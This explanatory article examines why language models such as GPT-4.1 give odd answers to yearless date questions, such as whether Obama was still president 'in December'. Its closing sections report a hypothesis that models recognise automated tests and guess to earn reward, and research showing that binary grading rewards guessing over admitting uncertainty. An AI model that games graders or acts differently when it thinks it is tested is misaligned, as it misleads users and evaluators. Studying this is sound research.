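# Do language models fail yearless date questions because of surface patterns?

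## What yearless date questions are and how models answer them

A yearless date question names a month or a day but no year. "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" is an example. People often ask such questions and seldom notice that the year is missing, because the date of the conversation and the tense of the verb usually make it clear. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes fill in the year differently than people do.

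Jan Betley, an AI safety researcher, drew attention to this in September 2025 with a post on the forum LessWrong, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* He put four questions to GPT-4.1, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Each question ended by asking for a one-word reply, except the one about Germany, which asked for a name only. The last column below shows what was true on the most recent occurrence of the month or day in question when he wrote.

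| Question | GPT-4.1's answer | True of the latest such date |
|---|---|---|
| Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December? | Yes | No. His presidency ended on 20 January 2017 |
| What was the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June? | Enslaved | Slavery in the United States ended in 1865 |
| Were any mammoths still alive in December? | Yes | No. The last known mammoths died about 4,000 years ago |
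| Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December? | Adolf Hitler | Olaf Scholz was chancellor on 7 December 2024 |

According to Betley, changing the month does not change the answer, and neither does replacing Obama with George Washington. He says he did not cherry-pick the questions, except for the Germany one "a bit", because the answer to that one changes with the day of the month.

The one-word limit is not the whole cause either. When he let GPT-4.1 write a full sentence about Alabama, the three answers he prints all mention segregation or Jim Crow, the laws that kept Black and white people apart in the American South long after slavery. He calls such answers potentially misleading, and a reader could indeed conclude that something special happened in Junes. The one-word answer, "Enslaved", fits the years before 1865, while Jim Crow lasted into the 1960s, so GPT-4.1 does not seem to have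 been describing one particular June.

### How the answers differ between models

Betley reports the highest-probability answer to each question, and GPT-4.1 usually assigned that answer a probability close to 100%. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the software then picks one. The probability of a one-token answer such as "Yes" is the probability of that token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens at each step.

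In *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, a blogger asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same question about a mountain's height 500 times. The model answered 1,611 in 494 trials and 1,622 in the other six, so the first answer had a probability of roughly 99%. A figure near 100% for "Yes" therefore means that GPT-4.1 would give that answer on almost every try. It doesn't show how the model reached the answer.

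GPT-4.1 is not alone. Betley saw the same behaviour in GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, though at different rates:

- GPT-4o shows it less than GPT-4.1. In a reply to a commenter he puts the contrast more strongly: GPT-4o usually guesses as a person would, and GPT-4.1 usually does not.
- GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, gives the human answer even less often than GPT-4.1. It is also much more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?".
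- Claude gives the odd answers to some of the questions but not to others.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro said "Yes" to the mammoths, after a reasoning trace that took the question to be about Decembers in general.

A reasoning trace is the text in which many recent models work through a problem before giving their final answer. GPT-5's minimal setting cuts most of this text, bringing the model closer to answering immediately.

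GPT-5's lower rate of human answers does not show that it says "Yes" about Obama more often than GPT-4.1 does. A model can fail to give the human answer either by saying "Yes" or by declining to guess. Declining may not be a failure at all, as Betley agreed with a commenter that a clever one-word reply of this kind is the best available behaviour. Comparing how often the two models say "Yes" would require the full split between "Yes", "No" and everything else, which Betley does not give.

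The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is harder to explain away, and it may be related to how developers train models. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers adjust the model using example answers and rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning), so that it follows instructions and does well on tests. Betley has the impression that the newest models give the strange answers significantly more often than older ones, and he wonders whether more reinforcement learning is the cause, but he did not test this.

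Related evidence suggests that post-training shifts how a model handles time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares base models, which have only been through pre-training, with versions later fine-tuned on example answers. The models favored the past tense even for future events, and the fine-tuned versions favored it more strongly. However, this finding is about verb tense, not Betley's questions.

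### How far the 2025 results can be trusted

Betley calls the post "relatively low-effort" and says he did not run many systematic evaluations. He ranks the models from his impressions, without counts or error bars. The exact probabilities he quotes for GPT-4.1 are firmer evidence, but they cover only a handful of prompts.

He also collected no human answers, so he only assumes that people take "December" to mean last December. The assumption is reasonable, and it is hard to imagine many people answering "Yes" to the mammoth question. The Obama question is less clear-cut. One reader commented that the title had made him think of December 2016, and that he had expected an argument about whether an outgoing president can really be "still serving". This is only one comment, but it shows that a human reader may not take "December" to mean last December, at least when the question is a headline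 about a president who left office long ago.

Betley tested the models without a system prompt, which is text that a company or programmer places ahead of the user's message, often with instructions and background facts. The system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's public site, includes the date, which may be why a commenter who tried the questions there could not reproduce the behaviour. Betley's results therefore describe models that were not given the date, unlike the chatbots most people use.

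The blogger Scott Alexander listed the mammoth question in *Links For October 2025* (2025) as a surprising failure, because language models are usually very good at the unstated assumptions that conversation relies on. His item prompted the LessWrong author Steffee to write a follow-up, *why does chatgpt think mammoths were alive in december* (2025).

Steffee used the ordinary ChatGPT app and started a new conversation for each question. A model that identified itself as GPT-4 answered that mammoths were alive in December, with or without the one-word limit. Without the limit, it added that December was "part of their natural environment". It answered "No" for a range of other extinct animals. Steffee reports that GPT-5 answered the mammoth question correctly.

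This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier report on GPT-5, because the conditions were different. Betley switched off most of the model's reasoning and supplied no system prompt, while Steffee used the app with its default settings. Steffee also concedes that a few answers may have come from the wrong model, because the only way to tell GPT-4 from GPT-5 was to ask the model which one it was, and Steffee did not always ask.

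No one appears to have published a repeat of the four questions on a model released in 2026. The closest test is in a news item, Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026). In January 2026, its reporters asked several systems whether 2027 was next year. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, answered no. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered no, but both corrected themselves within the same reply, and Claude's reply contained the right date all along. Gemini 3 got next year right. But this question states the year, so it doesn't test how models fill in a missing one. The answers in the table above came from a 2025 model, and it is unknown whether current models would give the same ones.

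### Why a "Yes" has several possible causes

On the most-recent reading, "December" means the latest December before the question was asked, so applying it requires knowing when that was. Software that processes news has to make this step explicit. *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) describes jaROTE, a program that completes partial dates in Japanese articles. When an article gives a month without a year, jaROTE needs the publication date to work out the year. It first fills in the year from that date, then switches to the following year if the nearby wording points to a future event.

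On the any-December reading, the question is whether the statement was true in at least one December. This seems an unnatural way to read everyday English, but the question is coherent and has a definite answer.

Obama was president from 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2017, which is the validity period of that fact. Someone who asks in September 2025 and intends the most-recent reading is asking about December 2024, which falls outside the period, so the answer is "No". On the any-December reading, the answer is "Yes" because the period includes eight Decembers, from 2009 to 2016.

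Both of those answers come from time tracking, which means comparing the time asked about with the period in which the fact held. A "Yes" doesn't prove that a model ignored the dates, because a model could use the exact dates of Obama's term, make the comparison without error, and still answer "Yes" because it compared the wrong set of Decembers.

A model can also reach the same word without any comparison, through a surface association, which is a learned link between words that often occur together. "Obama" and "president" occur together in a very large amount of text. If that link alone determines the answer, "in December" has no effect on it, and neither would any other month.

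So the "Yes" alone does not distinguish a surface association from the any-December reading, since both predict it. The variations in the original post do not help much, because both explanations still predict "Yes" when the month changes or when the question is about George Washington. His name has an equally strong link to the presidency, and his time in office, from 1789 to 1797, also included eight Decembers.

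"Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December?" has many true answers if any year will do, including Angela Merkel and Helmut Kohl. Reading the question that way therefore cannot by itself explain why GPT-4.1 named Hitler. Something else must have led to that answer, such as a link between words or a guess at the year the user had in mind. The Alabama question also has many true answers if any year will do.

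The answers about Washington and mammoths are also hard to explain by supposing that the model's assumed date is a few years old. A model that took the present to be 2015 would be right to say "Yes" about Obama on the most-recent reading. To be right about Washington, it would have to take the present to be the 1790s, and for mammoths, thousands of years ago. If trouble with the present causes the errors, the model must have no firm date to work from, rather than a slightly old one.

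Three explanations remain. The model may repeat learned associations, so that "Obama" and "president" produce "Yes" whatever the month. It may interpret the question differently from most people, for instance as being about any December, and answer that version correctly. Or it may lack a fixed present anchor, a date it treats as now, and so be unable to work out which December is the latest.

More than one of these could be true of the same model. A model without a present anchor can't apply the most-recent reading, so its answer has to come from something else, perhaps the any-December reading or a surface association.

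## The case that models repeat learned associations

On this view, a surface association determines a model's answer, such as the one between "Obama" and "president" or between "mammoths" and "still alive". A date affects the answer only if it has a strong association of its own, as 7 December does with Japan's 1941 attack on the American naval base at Pearl Harbor.

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, put a general version of this idea into mathematical form. They measure the association between some words in the prompt, s, and some words in the output, o, as

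Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o | s) / P(o)]

P(o) is the probability that o appears in the output for prompts in general, and P(o | s) is the probability that it appears when the prompt contains s. A positive Ψ means s makes o more likely. If the associations are independent, the log-probability of an output is log P(o) plus the Ψ of every group of words in the prompt.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers "Yes" to 10% of questions in general, that "Obama" together with "president" makes "Yes" nine times as likely, and that "December" leaves it unchanged. The probability of "Yes" is then 10% × 9 × 1 = 90%, and it stays at 90% if the user asks about June instead.

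A combination of words, such as "Obama" and "December 2020", may also have its own association with "No". A model that repeats learned associations could therefore still answer correctly when the question includes a year. The view only requires that, without a year, nothing in the question counts strongly against "Yes".

### Why the day of the month matters

*Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* contains the best evidence that models answer yearless date questions from learned associations. Betley asked GPT-4.1, "Were the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December nazis?" and required a one-word answer. The model gave "Yes" a probability of 100%, which fell to 20% when he changed the 7th to the 12th.

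Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and died in April 1945, so he held power through twelve Decembers. Each of them had a 7th and a 12th, and the Nazis ruled Germany on both. The possible explanations therefore predict different things:

| What determines the answer | 7 December | 12 December |
|---|---|---|
| The most-recent reading | No | No |
| The any-December reading | Yes | Yes |
| A link between "ruling Germany" and "nazis", with no effect from the date | Yes | Yes |
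| A link between the date and Pearl Harbor, or a guess that the user means 1941 | Yes | "Yes" less likely |
| GPT-4.1's probability of "Yes" | 100% | 20% |

Only the fourth row matches what GPT-4.1 did. The result counts against the any-December reading, at least for this question, but also against the simplest association account, in which "Germany" and "nazis" alone would be enough. Something about 7 December must have raised the probability.

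Betley thinks the model probably guessed that the user meant 1941 and had forgotten to write it, though he adds that "simple pattern-matching" is another way to describe this. Both descriptions predict the same two numbers, but pattern-matching would only require the model to link the date to the war, without interpreting what the user meant.

People rely on famous dates too. One commenter on the post gave the example "Who attacked America on September 11th?", which hardly anyone would take to be about last September. Associating a date with an event is often the right way to find the missing year. The Germany question is odder because it mentions neither America nor an attack, so the date is relevant to who ruled Germany only through its association with the Second World War.

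GPT-5's answers are harder to explain. On its minimal reasoning setting, it gave "Yes" a probability of about 50% on both 7 and 12 December, and much less on 4 December. A link to Pearl Harbor alone doesn't explain why the 7th and the 12th had equal results, and a link to December in general doesn't explain the drop on the 4th. Germany declared war on the United States on 11 December 1941, so a link between Nazi Germany and the days just after Pearl Harbor might account for part of the pattern. But Betley tried only three days with GPT-5 and reports only two for GPT-4.1 on this question, which is too few to show whether "Yes" becomes more likely around well-known dates.

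It is also unclear how far the Germany result applies to the other questions. "The people ruling Germany" suggests one particular government, while "any mammoths" makes it easier to read the question as being about any December, so a model could treat the two questions differently.

Another of Betley's examples changes the place instead of the date. He asked for a photo-like picture of the social status of Black people in Louisiana in June, then made the same request for Michigan. He tentatively suggests that the model assumed a period around 1950 for Louisiana but not for Michigan. Neither request contained a year, so if he is right, the name of the state changed the assumed period.

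The association view can reasonably explain why the date matters for Germany and the month does not matter for Obama, since Pearl Harbor has a famous date and Obama's presidency has no famous month. But it could have explained the opposite results almost as easily after the fact. Testing the view requires measuring how strong the associations are without looking at the answers they are supposed to explain.

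### Mammoths, flags and brachiosauruses

Steffee's tests with ChatGPT suggest that mammoths are a special case. ChatGPT answered "No" for Steller's sea cows, elephant birds, steppe bison, Neanderthals and several other extinct animals, but not for mammoths. Replacing December with March gave the same results for those other animals. Under the any-December reading, the answer would be "Yes" for all of them, because they all lived through the time of year now called December. A general difficulty with the present doesn't explain the difference either, since it should affect elephant birds as much as mammoths.

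Steffee's explanation is textual popularity, his term for the idea that a model's answers are correct roughly to the extent that correctness is common in the text it learned from and in the conversation so far. For mammoths, the popular text is about Wrangel Island, off the north coast of Siberia, where mammoths survived for thousands of years after disappearing elsewhere. Articles about the discovery of this population often mention that mammoths were still alive when the Egyptians built the pyramids. Steffee's search for mammoths and Wrangel Island returned over 100 news results. In his view, this coverage created an unusually strong link between "mammoths" and "still alive".

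When Steffee asked about "mainland mammoths" instead, the answer changed to "No". The explanation predicts this change because the news was about mammoths on an island. The any-December reading would still predict "Yes".

Steffee got a similar result with a question about flags that doesn't involve a month. He told the model that he needed 13 stars for an art project and asked whether an American flag would have 13 stars he could cut out. The model answered "Yes". It answered "No" when he changed the number to 12, 14, 15 or 48, even though the current flag has 50 stars, enough for any of these projects.

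The model seems to have taken the question to be about a flag with exactly that number of stars. Official American flags have had 13, 15 and 48 stars, so if the question were whether such a flag ever existed, the answer would be "Yes" for all three. The model answered "Yes" only for the 13-star flag, the original and by far the best known of the old designs. As with the Germany question, the answer depended on how well known the historical match was, not just on whether there was one.

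The most serious problem with this evidence is that Steffee does not print the prompts for the other animals. He describes them as questions about whether the animals were alive "last December". If the prompts contained the word "last", they could not be read as referring to any December, and the comparison with mammoths fails. He does print the mainland prompt, which says only "in December", so it is the better comparison. But "mainland" implies a contrast with mammoths on islands, and could lead a model to treat the question as one about when each population died out.

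Steffee also proposed the Wrangel Island explanation after seeing the result. He looked for something unusual about mammoths and found it, but he did not count comparable articles about the other animals or use the counts to predict which animals would get a "Yes". He was not always sure which model had answered, so some of the differences between questions could be due to differences between models.

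Steffee designed one experiment to test the broader idea. He asked which of five Roman gods an ancient Roman would turn to for help with fertility and motherly relations, and the model chose Ceres. When he began the same question by saying that he worked on NASA missions to Venus, the model chose Venus every time. This shows that irrelevant words in a prompt can shift an answer. However, he had considered or tried several other ambiguous names, including Amazon and Java, before finding one that worked this well. The extra words were also in his own prompt, so the test doesn't show that popular articles in the training text caused the mammoth answer.

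GPT-5 answered nearly all of Steffee's questions correctly, though it very probably learned from much of the same news about Wrangel Island as the models that failed. A popular phrase in the training text therefore cannot be enough to cause the error. A model that makes the error must also lack anything strong enough to outweigh the phrase.

GPT-5 reliably got the question "Had brachiosauruses gone extinct by the time of the Triassic period?" wrong. Both models said "Yes", but brachiosauruses lived in the Jurassic, after the Triassic. The question names the period, so the mistake can't come from choosing the wrong year. A learned association between dinosaurs and extinction would produce it. The question's format may also contribute, since a bare "No" would suggest that brachiosauruses were alive in the Triassic, which is also false. Steffee calls the error mystifying.

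### What word counts explain about factual answers

Researchers can measure the links directly when a model's training text is public. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, did this for GPT-J and the GPT-Neo models, open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They asked the models to complete factual sentences such as "The capital of Canada is" and counted how many documents in the Pile contained both the subject and each possible answer.

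The models were less accurate when the subject and the correct answer rarely appeared together. GPT-J, for example, completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with Google instead of Nokia. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct answer did.

For the rarest facts this share was 95%, but that figure is less informative than it looks, because when the correct answer almost never appears with the subject, nearly any wrong answer will have a higher count. A fairer sign of bias is how often the model's answers appeared with the subject. For these facts, they appeared on average in about 26% of the documents that mentioned the subject, compared with about 1% for the correct answers.

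The same counts also show why a model would learn to rely on such links. When Kang and Choi limited the choice to plausible answers for each type of fact, picking the word that appeared most often with the subject gave the correct answer about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J itself did.

Other researchers have since used the method to train models. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes CorVer, which rewards a model for sentences whose subject and object often appear together in Wikipedia. CorVer's count ignores the relation between the two, so it could not distinguish "Obama was president" from "Obama is president", which contain the same pair.

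Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when 10 training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. To test whether the training text causes this difference, they trained a smaller model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell after the deletion, most of all for questions that had many relevant documents.

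These older studies support only part of the case. They show that frequent links affect which facts a model can recall, and that models have the most trouble recalling rare ones. A later survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), finds that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare and time-related knowledge. But the dates of Obama's presidency appear in a vast number of documents, so a model that answers "Yes" for December has probably learned them. Evidence about models failing to use facts they have learned is therefore more relevant to the Obama question.

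*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that follow from a model's learned associations from errors with no such basis, using the open model LLaMA-3-8B. The association-based errors were concentrated among popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and made up only 1% of the answers about the least popular ones. Obama, Hitler and mammoths are the kind of popular subjects where such errors occur.

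Sun and colleagues looked for the exact words that trigger a false answer. In one case, they gave GPT-4o the web address of a scientific paper and asked for a summary. The model described a different, much more famous paper about Adam, a method for training neural networks. It gave the same false answer when they kept most of the address and replaced the rest of the prompt with random text, or with a story about a cat jumping over the moon.

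They also checked such triggers against the training text of Olmo-7B, an open model. The more often the false answer appeared in documents containing the trigger words, the more reliably the trigger reproduced the error (correlation 0.72). The mammoth explanation has no independent measurement of this kind.

### When a strong link produces an error

Models can follow an association even when they know the facts that rule it out. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that roughly fitted both people, then a fact that ruled one of them out. The model had to choose a name without searching the web. The researchers used separate questions to check whether the model knew the deciding fact about each person.

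Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, answered both of these separate questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. Across the models and settings, the overall error rate ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2. More reasoning reduced Claude's rate from 24% to 6%, but hardly changed GPT-5.2's. Gemini's low rate may be misleading, because the researchers used Gemini to help write the questions.

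Hu and colleagues conclude that the effect of "popularity" comes from links between a person and a particular award, institution, role or field. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, whereas a general preference for famous names should have led to more. GPT-5.2 on high reasoning was wrong in 8% of these cases and in 14% of the others. Applied to the yearless questions, this suggests that a "Yes" would have to come from Obama's specific link to the presidency, because his fame would not be enough to produce it.

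Hu and colleagues could not see the training text of these commercial models, so their evidence covers only behavior. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) created the associations themselves. They invented 50 pairs of people and continued the training of three open models on facts about them, varying how much more often the text linked a fact to one person than to the other. As the imbalance grew, the models more strongly preferred the person linked to the fact more often. On the researchers' scale, this preference rose from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2.

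In another experiment, they blanked out one keyword in each question about the scientists and measured how far this moved the model's preference between the two names. The average shift was 0.45 when the model had been wrong and 0.50 when it had been right. Strong links between a keyword and a name were therefore just as common when the model answered correctly. The errors depended on whether other evidence in the question outweighed the link.

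One difference between the scientist questions and yearless date questions supports the association view. The scientist questions state the deciding fact, and models sometimes fail to use it. "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" leaves out the deciding fact, the year, so the text contains even less to counter the link between "Obama" and "president".

Learned associations do not explain everything models do with words, though. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) followed models through training to see how they came to connect words with the surroundings described in a text. Early on, the models relied on how often words appeared together, but their later progress no longer followed those counts. Models may likewise rely on more than word pairs when they correctly answer other questions with unstated assumptions.

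Models also differ in how strongly a familiar word affects them. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) compared answers to reasoning problems before and after small changes, and found a strong bias toward "Linda", the name in a classic psychology puzzle. With one type of prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's success changed in one direction on 110 of 500 problems and in the other on 13. For GPT-4o, the numbers were 14 and 18, not a significant difference. However, GPT-4o did show a bias when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

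Such differences matter for explaining the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on Betley's questions. Both models' training data must have contained "Obama" and "president" together many times. If that association produces GPT-4.1's "Yes", something else has to explain why it affects GPT-4o so much less.

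## The case that models interpret the question differently from people

A model may know exactly when Obama was president, reason correctly, and still answer "Yes" because it interprets the question differently from the user. It might use the any-December reading and check whether Obama was ever president in a December. Or it might guess which year the question's author meant, as a student would with a badly worded exam question, and answer for that year.

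### The readings in symbols

Let u be the time when someone asks the question, and let P(t) mean that Obama is president at time t. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", ∈ means "falls within", ∧ means "and", and < means "is earlier than".

- **Any-December reading:** ∃d ∃t [d is a December ∧ d < u ∧ t ∈ d ∧ P(t)]
- **Most-recent reading:** ∃t [t ∈ d* ∧ P(t)], where d* is the latest December before u
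- **Guessed-year reading:** ∃t [t ∈ d(y) ∧ P(t)], where d(y) is the December of the year y that the author probably meant

For someone asking in September 2025, d* is December 2024, so the answer is "No" under the most-recent reading. Under the any-December reading, the answer is "Yes". Under the guessed-year reading, it is "Yes" if y is from 2009 through 2016 and "No" otherwise.

The most-recent reading also depends more on the date of the conversation. Under it, the right answer was "Yes" in June 2016 but "No" in June 2019, while under the any-December reading the answer was "Yes" on both dates and always will be. A model that doesn't know today's date can therefore apply the any-December reading with full confidence.

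The any-December reading makes the question strange to ask, because the answer would be "Yes" for every US president except William Henry Harrison and James Garfield, who both died before December of their first year in office. People rarely want to know this, so a listener has good reason to look for another meaning.

### Two accounts of the past tense

Linguists have long disagreed about a similar choice. The logician Arthur Prior treated the past tense as an operator that can be added to any statement p. As LibreTexts' *Tense relates Topic Time to the Time of Utterance* presents it, the rule is:

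past(p) is true at the time of speaking if and only if ∃t [t < the time of speaking ∧ p is true at t]

So "Obama was president" is true if he was president at any earlier time. Adding "in December" to this rule produces the any-December reading.

In 1973 the linguist Barbara Partee pointed out a problem with Prior's rule. A wife driving away from the house with her husband tells him, "I didn't turn off the stove." The rule allows two interpretations, depending on where "not" goes. Either she has never turned off the stove in her life, or there was some earlier time when she was not turning it off, which is true of everyone. She means that she didn't turn it off in the few minutes before they left, which matches neither interpretation.

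The linguist Wolfgang Klein used the term "topic time" for the time a statement is about, which is also commonly called reference time. On his account, the past tense only places this time before the moment of speaking, and the context has to supply the rest. The most-recent reading works the same way, since "was" shows that the December is in the past and the listener works out which one from context.

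Partee compared tenses to pronouns, since "she" also depends on context to pick out a particular person. Linguists still debate how far the parallel goes. According to *Some structural disanalogies between pronouns and tenses*, most current theories give the two quite different structures. But the argument about yearless date questions doesn't depend on the parallel, only on context narrowing the range of times. The formula for the most-recent reading narrows the range while keeping Prior's "there is at least one".

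### How people and programs fill in the year

In *A Principled Framework for Constructing Natural Language Interfaces to Temporal Databases* (1996), Androutsopoulos designed a program that turned English questions about time into database queries. One of his examples is "Who was the sales manager in January?" If the user has just asked several questions about the company in 1990, January most probably means January 1990; without any earlier questions, it most probably means January of the current year. If someone asks in September who the sales manager was in December, the past tense points to last year's December, because this year's is still to come.

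His own program did not follow these rules. It could not use context in this way, so it took "May" to mean any May and a past tense to mean any past time. In his notation, the Obama question would look roughly like this:

Part[december, d] ∧ At[d, Past[e, president(obama)]]

"Part" makes d one of the Decembers, "Past" requires Obama to be president at some past time e, and "At" places e within d. An optional number in "Part" selects a particular period, with −1 selecting the previous one. Without a number, d can be any December. A working program therefore produced the any-December reading when its designer left out the rules for context.

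Other programs do include those rules. HeidelTime, which Strötgen and Gertz (2012), in *Multilingual and cross-domain temporal tagging*, describe in detail, finds dates in text and converts them to a standard format. It deals with a bare "December" in four steps:

1. It matches the word against a list of months and looks up the number, 12.
2. It puts a placeholder where the year should go.
3. It picks a date to count from. In news, conversations and blog posts, this is the date of the document. In narratives such as Wikipedia articles, it is usually a date mentioned earlier in the text.
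4. It checks the tense. A past tense normally points to a December before that date, and a present or future tense to one after it.

In one news article, "December" appears with the past-tense verb "cited", and HeidelTime fills in December 1997. If a user sent the Obama question on 15 September 2025, the same steps would produce December 2024.

The third step may explain the models' answers. Someone who reads the sentence in a conversation counts back from today, but someone who reads it in a biography's chapter about 2012 takes it to mean December 2012. A model that treats the question as historical writing would choose a year from the period under discussion, which for Obama's presidency is 2009 to 2017. No one has tested whether models do this.

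Filling in a missing year is difficult even for a program built to do it. Strötgen, Zell and Gertz (2013) report in *HeidelTime* that their program beat all competitors in a contest for finding and interpreting dates. But when it gave an incomplete date the wrong value, a main cause was that it counted from the wrong date or in the wrong direction, for example because it misidentified the tense.

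People seem to follow similar rules without noticing. A commenter on *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* wrote that "What are we doing in December?" refers to this year, "What are we doing in January?" to next year, and "What did we do in December?" to last year. Another commenter imagined reading newspaper cuttings from an invented country with a 14-month calendar, then being told today's date and asked who was king in one of its months. He expected that he would make many mistakes but would still understand that the question was about the most recent such month.

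There are exceptions, such as the attack of September 11th. A commenter also gave the example "Who tried to burn the houses of parliament on 5th November?", which British readers would connect with the Gunpowder Plot of 1605. Both examples describe a famous event and give its exact day, so readers can infer the year. The Obama question doesn't mention such an event, and the commenter did not think these cases fully explained the models' answers.

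The reader who took the title to mean December 2016 was answering the same question as the models. That was Obama's last December in office, and the word "still" may have suggested it, because people usually say "still serving" when they expect the service to be ending. "Still alive" has the same effect in the mammoth question. A person can therefore reach a "Yes" by guessing a year, without taking the question to mean any December, though we can't tell from a single comment how common this is.

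### Gemini's reading of the mammoth question

The clearest evidence for the any-December reading is the reasoning trace that Betley prints from Gemini 2.5 Pro for the one-word mammoth question.

The trace begins by noting that the question is ambiguous and that its wording "leans towards a specific year". A few lines later, without giving a reason, it interprets the question as asking whether mammoths lived through Decembers at any point in their history. It describes this as more a matter of logic than of historical fact and raises the possibility that the question is a trick. Gemini then answers "Yes".

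Betley then asked whether Gemini was really sure that this was the question. Gemini replied that its interpretation was the most direct and logical one. It also offered another reading, in which the question is whether anyone can prove that at least one mammoth was still living in the last December before extinction. It described this version as harder to answer, because no one knows exactly when the last mammoth died.

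Betley objects that Gemini's alternative reading makes no logical sense. At the least, it makes the question trivial, because some mammoth must have been alive in the last December before extinction, whenever that was. Gemini's reading does resemble the commenter's guess of December 2016, since each picks the last December before something ended. But Gemini never offered the December before the conversation as a possible meaning, even when Betley's challenge gave it a reason to look for others.

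A trace like this shows that the model can put the any-December reading into words, but it doesn't prove that the reading caused the answer. The model might have been inclined towards "Yes" from the start because of a surface association, and then written a justification to fit. The second explanation, from Gemini, is weaker evidence than the first because Gemini wrote it after answering, when asked whether it was sure. A better test would be to replace the trace with one that settles on last December and see whether the answer changes to "No". If it stayed "Yes", that would suggest the interpretation in the trace doesn't determine the answer.

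Gemini's trace also may not explain GPT-4.1's behavior, since GPT-4.1 answered immediately and left no reasoning to inspect. The results with extinct animals and with 7 and 12 December suggest that models do not apply the any-December reading to every question.

Betley suggests, in an explanation he labels "very speculative", that training on mathematics and code may encourage models to interpret unclear questions using quantifiers, such as "there exists a December when". This is at least a reasonable guess about formal languages. Leaving the year out of a database query makes it accept every year, as it did in Androutsopoulos's notation. Similarly, a mathematician who sees a variable with no value asks whether some value would work. If Betley is right, models with more of this training should use the any-December reading more often, but he did not test this.

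### What the Alabama sentences add

GPT-4.1's three full sentences about Alabama all begin with "In June" and use the past tense. Two continue with "during the era of segregation", and the third uses "historically".

GPT-4.1 chose one period and described it, which fits the guessed-year reading better than the any-December reading, except that it guessed an era instead of a year. Over all the Junes in Alabama's history, Black people were enslaved, then legally free, then segregated, and later protected by civil rights laws. An answer covering any June would have to mention more than one of these periods or explain that the answer depends on the year.

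The sentence format also makes the guess visible. A user who reads "during the era of segregation" can tell that the answer is about the past and ask again, whereas the one-word answer "Enslaved" doesn't indicate a period. But "In June" only repeats part of the question and adds nothing to the answer, which is also what we would expect if the month had no influence on it.

GPT-4.1's answer changed from slavery to segregation between the two formats, which is a problem for the view that a model first interprets the question and then answers it. If the model had assumed a year before it began to write, the length of the reply should not have changed the era. But the format may have changed which year the model assumed, because a request for one word makes the question look like a different kind of question.

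### The exam-question hypothesis

A commenter on Betley's post suggested that models interpret the question differently from people. He said that if he knew only that "Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December?" came from a set of American history exams, he would answer Hitler, because such exams mention Germany and that date mainly when covering the Second World War. He thinks that newer models earn more of their training reward from automated graders than older models did, and so have more to gain from recognizing an automated test. Such tests often ask for a one-word answer because a program can easily check it.

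He supported this with a reasoning trace from GPT-5 for the Alabama question. GPT-5 considered whether the question came from a trivia dataset, and later whether it was a crossword clue. It looked for events in June, found the census of 1 June 1860, which recorded people as free or enslaved, and chose "enslaved". The trace explicitly follows the guessed-year reading. However, GPT-4.1 gives the same kind of answer for any month, so the June census cannot explain its answer of "Enslaved".

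Some tests do include questions with a missing year. ArchivalQA, for example, contains questions based on *New York Times* articles published between 1987 and 2007, some of which have no clear date without the article. A model that took "December" to mean last December would often get such a question wrong, because the expected answer depends on when the article appeared.

The commenter connected his idea to a paper written mostly by OpenAI researchers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because the usual way of grading them rewards it. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is:

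p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know" scores 0, so a guess is better even when p is 1%.

Their solution is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model so in advance. They propose a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score of a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold.

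The same calculation applies to the Obama question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 60% probability to the grader expecting "Yes" and 40% to "No". It could also reply "Year?", but that would count as a failure to answer on most tests.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of "Yes" | Expected score of "No" | Score of "Year?" | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | "Yes" |
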